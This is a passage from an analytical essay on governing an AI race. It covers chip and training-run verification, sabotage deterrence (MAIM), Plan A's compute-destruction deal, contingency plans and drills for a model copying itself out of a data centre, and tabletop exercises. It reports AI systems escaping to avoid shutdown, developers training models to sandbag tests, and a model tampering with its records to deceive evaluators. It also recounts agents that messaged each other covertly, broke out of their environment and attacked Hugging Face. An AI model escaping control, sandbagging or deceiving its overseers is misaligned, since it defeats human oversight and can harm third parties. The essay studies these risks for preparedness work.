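Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and later count the chips in each data centre. The weak points are chips sold before the counting began, smuggled chips and factories that a government hides. The table shows what a hidden site could do, assuming each chip is an H100 that runs at 40 percent of peak speed and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The last column is for a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models.

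| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach the draft treaty's limit (10^24) | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites or power records would probably reveal it. A site with 10,000 chips could pass for a factory. A training run there would exceed the treaty's limit in three days, almost certainly before anyone noticed, but would then need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations. The low limit gives inspectors those months to find the site. If the treaty allowed runs just below 10^26, a cheater could start from a legal model and would need much less hidden computing to pull ahead.

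Smuggling on the scale already seen would be a serious problem for such an agreement. Prosecutors say three people diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, those servers would contain about 62,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under seven weeks.

### Checking what the chips do

At a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are but not what they are computing. Training a large model tends to use many chips at a steady rate, while the load from customers rises and falls during the day. But the two are getting harder to tell apart, because in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train agents, a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. Inspectors could also ask for records of a training run and repeat a randomly chosen section to see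 whether the results match.

Random checks can work well if inspectors can recognise forbidden jobs. Suppose they examine 50 jobs a day. If 1 percent of jobs are forbidden, they have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one within a week. If only 0.1 percent are forbidden, the chance is 30 percent after a week and 78 percent after a month. Inspectors therefore tend to find large violations sooner than small ones, which is roughly what a treaty needs. Random checks don't help with undeclared sites.

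### Checking models and research

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they can only be run once the model exists. A developer can also hide its best model or train it to do badly on the tests. Embedded evaluators make it harder to hide a model because they can see unreleased systems. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so a check on released products would have missed it.

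Research speed is the hardest of the four to measure from outside. The Straits Times reports that METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Checking Anthropic's 14-day wait also requires this kind of access. A monthly inspection could come after the wait had ended, but an evaluator with access to the company's records could see within a day whether researchers were using the new model.

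Rival governments are unlikely to give each other that access. Wagman points out that evaluators inside a company don't show Beijing or Washington whether the other country's labs have carried on in secret. An inspector who could read a lab's research records could also steal its methods. The two sides could use inspectors from a neutral body who answer only agreed questions, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit. For anything else, they would have to rely on their intelligence services and on employees willing to report violations. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect and wants cheating to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that neither side finds it worthwhile.

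The faster research advances, the faster inspectors must work. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, work that would first take the hidden site with 10,000 chips nine and a half months would take about three months a year later, and about one month a year after that. The draft treaty bans some research for this reason. But researchers don't need a data centre to come up with a better training method, and they could run small tests on a cluster of 16 chips, which the treaty doesn't monitor.

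## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Inspections help only if a state can act on what they reveal. Trade penalties take time to hurt, and a government that expected to dominate its rivals soon might not mind them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to use sabotage, which is faster. They argue that if one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, and that a state that foresees this has a reason to hold back. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

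The idea is partly a prediction that great powers will behave this way whether or not anyone plans it. It is also advice to make the standoff as stable as possible, so that the United States and China develop AI slowly while each can still stop the other.

A state would start by spying on its rival's project and could then interfere with it covertly, for instance by corrupting a training run. It would turn next to open cyberattacks, and to physical attacks on data centres only as a last resort. Each step warns the rival that a worse one may follow and leaves time to negotiate. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that governments should discuss in advance what would provoke each step.

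### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return, but the two differ in important ways.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
| When it acts | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
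| What provokes it | A nuclear strike, which nobody could miss | A judgement about research inside a rival's labs |
| Whether the target can strike back | Yes, which deters the first strike | Yes, which may deter the sabotage |

Tan gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike. Suppose a strike costs 20, and the attacker loses 1,000 if any of the other side's weapons survive. With a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the prize must be worth at least (20 + 0.1 × 1,000)/0.9, or about 133. With a 50 percent chance, it must be worth at least 1,040. Doubling the damage from retaliation roughly doubles both figures. But in Tan's model of the AGI race, a bigger disaster doesn't make firms more cautious, because it would hit a firm that held back just as hard. Sabotage could restore some caution, since it hurts only the side that tries to go first.

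A nuclear-armed target can retaliate against the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States do, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either would respond to missiles.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM could make retaliation as reliable as nuclear deterrence does, or that a victim could always identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage disables a project no matter who carries it out. That answers the objection about deterrence, but when sabotage is anonymous, the victim might blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

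### Seeing the project and stopping it

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that monitoring a rival's work is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little prompting to spy on AI labs, most of which have lax security. They accept that poor visibility could lead to mistaken attacks, but say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM.

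In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney points out that even if China learned through spying exactly what an American lab was doing, it could still misjudge where the work would lead. He also thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models can become superintelligent.

Visibility also conflicts with security. Delaney says people who favour MAIM might want labs to forgo the highest level of protection, so that rivals could watch them and cyberattacks would still work. The same weaknesses would let a rival steal the model. By this logic, the thousands of security fixes that Anthropic made while it delayed its next training run helped prevent theft but slightly weakened deterrence.

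Stopping a project looks easier than judging it. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and Hendrycks and Khoja say a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. But destroying a data centre doesn't erase what its researchers know, so sabotage mostly just delays a project. Delaney counts it as successful if the delay is six months, which could be enough for a rival four to nine months behind to catch up.

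### Where the line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja propose to draw the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that machines carry out with full autonomy, not AI that merely assists human researchers. But assistance turns into autonomy gradually. AI already does much of the work at the leading companies, and a foreign agency would struggle to tell whether the people there still direct the research or just approve it. Delaney notes that a leader in the race could also add computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

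Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is. This is a fair point about vague threats in general, but a collapsed power grid is obvious, while two governments could look at the same lab and disagree in good faith about whether it had crossed the line.

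### Whether an attack would stay limited

The argument that sabotage would stay limited depends on states escalating in steps, because a state that begins with cyberattacks can stop there if its rival backs down. Building data centres far from cities and military bases would also make an attack on them less deadly and less likely to escalate. But AI runs on the same infrastructure as much of the economy, so the victim may perceive a larger attack than the saboteur intended.

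Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a state may risk nuclear war to prevent a dangerous shift in power. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. An attack on AI infrastructure during a crisis there could look like the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

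### Whether the threat would be believed

A threat can also fail because the target doubts it will be carried out and ignores it. Delaney recalls China's many "final warnings," which had little consequence. Gradual escalation would help, since a state that has already carried out smaller threats is easier to believe.

A group of RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman raises a deeper objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or carries on and is attacked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a determined rival towards less alarming methods and make it spend money on defences. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. This reply defends MAIM more as a way to slow a race than to deter one. A better answer is that the two losses are unequal. Companies serve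 customers from the same kinds of data centres they use for research, so a state that stopped voluntarily could keep a very profitable industry that missiles would destroy. A precise cyberattack on one training run wouldn't cause that extra loss.

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, recommended that American officials rehearse a crisis in which they must decide when and how to keep China from building AGI. His report, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, which would remove much of the reason to attack. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French trade article, quotes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

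The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, left out that warning. A day later, 看看新闻 told a Chinese audience in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) that the report had exposed America's "black hand". Such publicity makes the threat more believable, but also gives China a reason to hide and protect its data centres.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out sabotage that causes a delay of at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out the sabotage and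 the United States does not back down, which could lead to a major war. These are one analyst's guesses, but if the first two steps are likely, it matters a great deal whether the United States would back down.

### Three months away, perhaps

Suppose a follower suspects that the leader is three months from automating AI research and will then dominate it. The follower could be wrong, because the leader may be years away or have no wish to dominate anyone. Being dominated would be a loss of 100. The follower can choose between two attacks:

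- a cyberattack, with a 40 percent chance of stopping the project and a 5 percent chance of starting a war;
- a missile strike, with an 80 percent chance of stopping the project and a 50 percent chance of starting a war.

If p is the chance that the follower is right, a missile strike reduces the follower's expected loss from domination by 0.8 × 100p but adds half the loss from a war. The table shows how sure the follower must be before each attack is better than doing nothing.

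| Cost of war | Cyberattack | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 31% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 200 | 25% | Never worth it |
| 400 | 50% | Never worth it |

If war is as bad as domination and the follower is 70 percent sure that the rival's project is dangerous, it expects to lose 70 by doing nothing, 64 with a missile strike and 47 with a cyberattack. It therefore chooses the cyberattack, despite a 30 percent chance that the project is harmless.

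Strong defences make attacks rarer, but worse when they happen. Suppose that the leader has protected its systems so well that a cyberattack can't work. The follower launches missiles instead, because 64 is still better than 70. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the most violent threat would remain. But a follower that was only 50 percent sure would have launched a cyberattack and would not launch missiles, so in that case the same protection would have prevented an attack.

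A leader can also try to make the follower less afraid. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, observe that a rival may doubt that decisive dominance is possible, that the United States is on course for it, or that the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the follower gives each of these three claims a 60 percent chance of being true, it is only about 22 percent sure that it faces domination. In the example, that justifies a cyberattack but not missiles. If American reassurance halved the probability of the third claim to 30 percent, the combined probability would fall to 11 percent, and a cyberattack would no longer be worthwhile either.

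Reassuring a rival is difficult because any promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. Patell and Guest suggest public pledges and rules in AI models that protect other countries' sovereignty, but a government that already dominated the world would have little to fear from breaking its word, and a new president might never have intended to keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja think such promises would not reassure Russia, for example. Patell and Guest agree that they would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain of being dominated. Their argument concerns a rival that is unsure whether it would be dominated and only needs to become a little less afraid.

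### Why speed matters

The follower's third choice is to wait and learn more. Suppose it is 70 percent sure the leader's project is dangerous, war would mean a loss of 100, and its spies will know for certain in a month. If the leader can't finish within the month, waiting cuts the missile option's expected loss from 64 to 49, because the follower never bombs a harmless project.

Waiting is riskier if the leader's project might become impossible to stop in the meantime. On these numbers, a follower that has only missiles should still wait unless the chance of this is above 71 percent. A follower that can use a cyberattack should act at once if the chance is above 6 percent, since it loses little by hacking a project that turns out to be harmless. A slow race therefore favours spying, minor sabotage and holding off on missile strikes. If the last stage of the race takes only weeks, the follower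 has to attack on suspicion or not at all. Because the leader knows this, it has more reason to hide its progress and hurry.

Estimates differ on how long that stage would last. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks that self-improving AI could become superintelligent within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections run from months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if necessary. An earlier line would give states more time, but they would also have to threaten projects that are less clearly dangerous, and a follower with weaker evidence should be less willing to risk a war.

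If progress is very slow, the threat loses its purpose because, as Delaney notes, a follower who expects to keep up has no reason to attack. MAIM is most useful at intermediate speeds, when the leader could pull away within a year or two and its rivals would have months to notice.

### Using the threat to enforce a deal

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a rival can punish a secret advance only by starting to race too. That can't undo the lead, but sabotage could. In their review of earlier work, they cite MAIM and a 2026 plan by the AI Futures Project as ways to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through threats of sabotage.

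The plan is a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that the two countries would move their chips to monitored data centres and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. China would have a reason to accept because it is behind and an enforced tie is better than losing.

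The AI Futures Project calls its way of enforcing a deal between the United States and China "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips would work only while China kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. China's data centres would be in Canada and depend on American messages in the same way. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres.

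This arrangement deals with several of the problems above. Each side could reach the other's chips without bombing its homeland, and both would have agreed to the penalty beforehand. It also addresses the danger that a slowdown leaves behind conditions for a much faster explosion of progress if the deal collapses, which is the "dry tinder" of Forethought's title. Destroying the chips would remove the computing power that would drive that explosion.

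It is less clear what counts as breaking the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes the standoff in detail but includes almost no procedure for making decisions within it. A forum post, *5 plan a scenarios*, warns that a country could use a false alarm about superintelligence to justify an attack, because research progress is much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

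False alarms would be more dangerous if sabotage were reliable and unlikely to start a war, and the saboteur expected to lose nothing in return. In the example above, suppose that cutting off the leader's chips had a 95 percent chance of stopping its project and only a 1 percent chance of starting a war, with a loss of 100. The follower would cut them off if it were just over 1 percent sure that the leader was cheating. But under Plan A, the follower would expect to lose its own data centres in return. If that were a loss of 30, it would need to be about 33 percent sure.

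## What a worst-case plan contains

The follower in the last example has worked out how sure it must be before it cuts off the leader's chip supply. If it also decides what evidence would count, who gives the order and how to limit the damage afterwards, it has a contingency plan, which is a response prepared in advance for an event that may never happen. Such a plan needs a decision-maker and a trigger, an observable event that puts the plan into effect.

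A forecast gives the chance of an event but no response to it. Delaney's estimate that Chinese sabotage has about a 25 percent chance of making the United States back down is a forecast. A strategy, such as Amodei's plan to slow down while keeping the American lead, guides choices all the time. A preventive rule, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, also applies all the time and is meant to keep the event from happening. A contingency plan takes over if the rule fails. For example, if a model starts to copy itself out of a data centre, the plan might let the night security officer disconnect the centre without asking anyone.

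### How bad a case to plan for

Here, "worst case" means the worst outcome plausible enough to prepare for. Starting from the worst outcome anyone can imagine would produce the same plan for every event, because that outcome is nearly always human extinction. But a planner who rules out too many outcomes will miss the cases that matter most. The table gives invented figures for three ways a model might escape.

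| Outcome | Chance | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, on a server the company can trace | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| Copies in several countries | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Copies in the systems that control power grids | 0.2% | 100,000 | 200 |

With a cutoff of 5 percent, the planner would prepare only for the first outcome, and with a cutoff of 1 percent, for the first two. Both cutoffs exclude the third outcome, which accounts for 90 percent of the expected loss, so the cutoff should be lower for worse outcomes. But nobody can estimate such small chances well. If the real chance of the third outcome were 0.002 percent, its expected loss would be only 2, and most of the money should go to preparing for the second.

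*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the impossible cases, nobody could carry out a response plan, so only work done beforehand helps. For example, physical switches that let people shut down power plants whatever the software does might turn an impossible case into a costly one.

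Because small probabilities are so uncertain, many planners use scenarios, which describe what might happen without claiming that it is likely. In March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office and the think tank CIGI brought together about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives to discuss five of them. In the mildest, AI stalls at roughly its current level, and in the worst, nobody can control a superintelligence. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on the workshop, describes a stall as unlikely but includes it to mark one end of the range. *The future of AI*, from the think tank CFG, has five scenarios with two endings each, so policymakers can test a policy against ten futures. A policy that helps in most of them is safer than one that depends on a particular forecast.

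### Five cases for an AI race

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list slow dangers, such as people gradually handing over their decisions to AI. A contingency plan suits these poorly, because no single event marks the time to act. The main sudden cases in an AI race are:

- Loss of control. The AI need not be hostile, since many systems reacting to each other could also do damage faster than people can intervene.
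- A rival's sudden breakthrough. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, imagine that China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and that an American company then announces it has got there.
- Theft of a leading model, which could erase a lead overnight.
- A mass-casualty attack using AI. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, describe a pandemic that begins when an AI-generated virus escapes by accident, while several states and other groups hurry to get similar weapons.
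- War over AI projects, such as a missile strike on a data centre or an invasion of Taiwan to seize its chip factories.

One case can also cause another or be mistaken for it. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional model expects its American developer to shut it down, so it escapes by secretly helping Chinese spies steal it. If a company left theft to its security staff and escape to its safety researchers, each group might understand only part of what was happening.

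### The parts of a plan

China's emergency law divides the work into four stages: preparing for disasters, watching for early signs of them, responding when they happen and rebuilding afterwards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats this system as a foundation for handling AI disasters. A usable plan for one event needs more detail:

- indicators that someone watches, such as the amount of data leaving a network;
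- a trigger, meaning the reading at which the response begins;
- a named person who decides, with a deputy;
- response options and the cost of each;
- a way to reach rivals, who may be the next victims or the first suspects;
- rehearsals;
- recovery, including the conditions for switching systems back on and a review of what went wrong.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a similar checklist for whole countries. It gives credit for exercises involving AI only if they took place in 2024 or later, which is sensible because the technology changes so fast.

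Gruetzemacher sorts the response options by how disruptive they would be. The least disruptive affect at most one data centre. The next level includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of the internet. The most drastic option is to shut off electricity and factories, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge, because they act automatically and are easy to reset. Against an AI that resists control, he prefers measures that a person authorises and keeps in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone. He thinks the most drastic measures are generally unsuited to automatic triggers, since a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

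### The first 72 hours after an escape

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a developer's monitoring system reports that 2 terabytes of data, the size of the company's newest unreleased model, have gone to a rented server abroad. At one gigabit per second, the transfer took about four and a half hours. The company had set the alarm to trigger at the full size of the model. If it had chosen a tenth of that, the alarm would have come after 27 minutes, before most of the model had been sent.

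| Hours | What people know | Who decides | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Something the size of the model has left | Night security officer | Cut outgoing connections, stop the model's internal use and save the logs | Lost research time |
| 2–12 | The model sent the copy itself | Chief executive | Tell the government, have the cloud provider shut down the server and warn other developers | Embarrassment and lost business |
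| 12–24 | The copy had already made others | A designated minister or official | Have cloud providers search for copies, freeze the accounts that pay for them and call foreign governments | Some innocent customers lose service |
| 24–72 | Some copies are in other countries | Head of government | Ask those countries to shut them down and consider disconnecting whole cloud regions | Serious economic damage |

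The lower rows assume that the people in the upper rows act quickly and that a government has legal powers it may not have. Suppose the copies start at one site and double every 12 hours, and investigators have a 90 percent chance of finding and shutting down each site.

| Hours after the escape | Sites | Chance of removing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 24 | 4 | 66% |
| 48 | 16 | 19% |
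| 72 | 64 | 0.1% |

Gruetzemacher calls the early period the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few machines that people can identify. Growth also costs money. If each site needs 32 chips that rent for $2.50 an hour each, 64 sites cost about $5,100 an hour. Freezing a system's accounts would slow it down if it pays for its chips, but not if it steals computing power.

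The company in this example learns who is responsible within hours. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the two companies took days to trace the attack, and many experts first suspected a foreign government, according to *The Thought*, a commentary on Substack. A plan should therefore start with steps, such as cutting the connection and saving the logs, that make sense whether the cause is a model, a thief or an engineer who sent a backup to the wrong place.

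Contact with rivals is the hardest part to improvise. If a copy of the escaped system turns up in a Chinese data centre, a call over the new incident channel would warn the Chinese government, but it would also reveal where to find the leading American model. The plan should specify in advance what to disclose. Signs that help others recognise the system are safer to share than its location, though a capable rival could use them to find and keep a copy.

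The emergency continues after the known copies stop running, because a system might have hidden its parameters in pieces on home devices, as Gruetzemacher warns, and could restart once people restore the network. Someone has to decide how long to search for those pieces before reconnecting, under pressure from every business still offline.

### False alarms

Most alarms about rare events are false. Suppose the chance of a real escape is 2 percent a year, the company's system would catch it 95 percent of the time, and the system also raises ten false alarms a year. Only about one alarm in 500 is then real. Even a response that would certainly prevent the harm is worth taking only if the harm would be more than about 500 times the cost of the response. Disconnecting one data centre for an hour probably meets that condition, while closing a cloud region probably doesn't.

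Suppose a second check rejects 99 percent of false alarms and confirms 90 percent of real ones. An alarm that passes both checks then has about a 15 percent chance of being real, so the harm needs to be only about seven times the cost of the response to justify it. This favors making the first step cheap, automatic and easy to undo, and requiring confirmation before each more expensive one. The confirmation must be fast, though, because in the example above a day's delay cuts the chance of removing every copy from 90 to 66 percent.

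After false alarms have interrupted their work ten times in a year, researchers in a hurry will want to raise the threshold or switch off the automatic step.

### Why plan for the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that national security leaders rarely choose which crises they face. The attacks of September 11 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Revolutions in the Arab world drew Barack Obama back to the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but mostly had not planned for the worst outcomes. Chorev and Predd think that AI could bring a comparable shock this decade and that governments should therefore prepare whether or not they expect AGI soon.

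The examples used to argue for worst-case planning are all surprises that happened. Officials have also prepared for many crises that never came, and a list of those would make planning look wasteful. The examples show that being unprepared is harmful, but they don't help a government choose which of many possible disasters to prepare for. The argument for planning is most convincing for measures that are cheap or useful anyway, which RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls "no regret" investments. Backup systems for hospitals, for instance, would also help after an ordinary cyberattack.

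A government should assume the worst when it chooses which plans to write, but use its best estimate of the danger when it decides whether to carry one out. In the earlier example of a follower that feared domination, a missile attack was better than doing nothing only if the follower was more than 62.5 percent sure of the danger, assuming war was as bad as domination. A government that assumed the worst about its rival would attack long before it had enough evidence to be that sure.

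### When preparation looks like aggression

A rival can see some preparations but not the reasons for them. A country that protects its data centres and stores spare chips may be getting ready for an accident or for a war it intends to start. This is the security dilemma again, and options for attacking a rival's project are the part of a plan that worsens it most. Recovery plans and emergency telephone lines are much less alarming, and a government can share them openly.

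Planning for a rival's breakthrough is risky because the obvious response is to go faster. In the six runs of the Two Moonshots exercise, players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation for American AI companies. Predd and colleagues report that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage were more willing to consider steps that could make a crisis between the two countries less stable.

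A worst-case plan needs to require strong evidence before it takes effect. If a report of a secret Chinese project were enough to suspend safety reviews, a false report could start a real race, much as the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles pushed the United States to build its own faster in the 1950s.

Good emergency plans might also make developers less careful. In Gan's model, labs go faster when safety research improves, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. A developer that trusted the government to catch an escaped model might take a similar risk, though no study here has measured that effect. Emergency plans are still worth having, but this possible effect is a reason not to exaggerate what they can do.

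### Plans that only reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters such as huge oil spills and nuclear war. He called many of them "fantasy documents" because the organisations that wrote them had little experience of such events and no good reason to think the plans would work. The plans mainly persuaded the public, and sometimes the organisations themselves, that the danger was under control.

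AI emergencies are a likely subject for such documents, since almost nobody has experience of them. A plan might state that the government will shut down infected machines. Former officials and analysts wanted to do this when they faced a fictional attack by AI agents in a RAND exercise, but they didn't know which machines were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. A plan is more believable if it names the people who would carry it out and they have practised it.

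Gruetzemacher's most drastic option, cutting off a country's electricity, has a similar weakness. Few leaders would do it on uncertain evidence, knowing that many people would die. He argues that backup power and stores of food and medicine would make leaders more willing to do it by reducing the harm. Without them, the option is probably unrealistic.

### What happens when people rehearse

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. One example is Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race. It usually has eight to twelve players in four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, a team takes up to two political actions and divides its research effort among projects, which it can do in secret. A facilitator decides the results, partly with dice, and a final roll determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

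*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. No team ever delayed its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader. When teams did agree to slow down or develop AI jointly, which was rare, at least one party usually cheated.

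These games were not independent samples of real decisions. If they had been, finding no cases of delay in 43 would imply that the true rate was almost certainly below 7 percent. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they had filled in their standard report for only 17 of the games. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* notes that the rules assume powerful AI will come soon and will probably be dangerous. In the Paris game that TIME watched, a team released an AI that it wasn't sure was safe, and the AI killed everyone. The facilitator, Gruetzemacher, hoped players would leave with a sense of "how fast things can go catastrophically wrong", which is a good aim for teaching but not for measurement. Players also have no future to protect in the final turn, so gambling is more attractive to them than it would be to a real company.

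In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen people, usually playing the president's senior security advisers, spend two hours on a single crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. They discuss what to recommend, then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse. The exercises adapt a method that RAND had used to study nuclear proliferation, as RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains. By autumn 2025 RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the project. RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

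The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried it out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that in all four runs, the players' response depended on knowing who was responsible. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared for a conflict over Taiwan, but against a rogue AI they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, and all four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing for such an emergency.

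*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals misuse a model from a developer funded by the players' own government, and then an equally capable open-weight model appears. The table compares these exercises with the others.

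| Exercise | Runs | What players most needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A way to check claims about AGI and judge whether being first would bring a lasting advantage |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A quick way to identify the attacker |
| Viral Uplift | 10, with 119 people | Early warning of outbreaks |
| European exercises | 3 | An agreed threshold for a national crisis |

The European result is the most useful for anyone writing a plan. Without an agreed trigger, officials debated what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model because the government had no trustworthy way to test it.

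The AI Futures Project used tabletop exercises to prepare *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of a race to superintelligence. A story based on exercises is weaker evidence than a record of them, because readers can't see how often players made the same choices. But a story can still expose a gap in a plan. In the 2026 sequel about a stolen model, officials ask two rival AI systems to test each other for hidden goals. The more dangerous one tampers with its own records and casts doubt on the other, so human experts can't reach a clear verdict. A plan that takes effect only when tests show that the model is hostile would fail in that situation.

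Some exercises are secret. Jake Sullivan told TIME that in 2022, as President Biden's national security adviser, he began a classified process in which officials played American and Chinese moves against each other. He hasn't revealed how it ended.

A single run of an exercise can show that nobody knows whom to call, that two agencies expect to give the same order, or that a plan depends on a tool that doesn't exist. It can't show how likely a crisis is, and it is weak evidence of what leaders would do with real lives and careers at stake. The choice of players also matters. In one run of Robot Insurgency, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts.

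Comparing runs could help show which tools are worth building. Smith and colleagues propose to repeat their scenario with tools that earlier groups lacked, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If the new groups agreed sooner on a response that suited the real attacker, that would be some evidence for building the tool. If they argued just as long, the money might be better spent on something else.

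## How prepared governments and companies are

In May 2026, AI agents at OpenAI began to send each other messages through Artifactory, a program the company uses to store software. Nobody had intended them to do this. In early July the agents broke into Artifactory and caused an outage. They then used another flaw in the program to reach the internet and attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report. Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them.

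At least five weeks passed between the first sign and the attack, which began on 7 July. Hugging Face reported the intrusion within days, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The public waited another five weeks for the full explanation. The delay before the attack did more harm, since an engineer who had understood the messages in May could have stopped the agents before they reached anyone else's systems.

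OpenAI also found that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It had switched off some safeguards for the test, so it was watching an unreleased model less closely than the models it sold.

### Reporting deadlines

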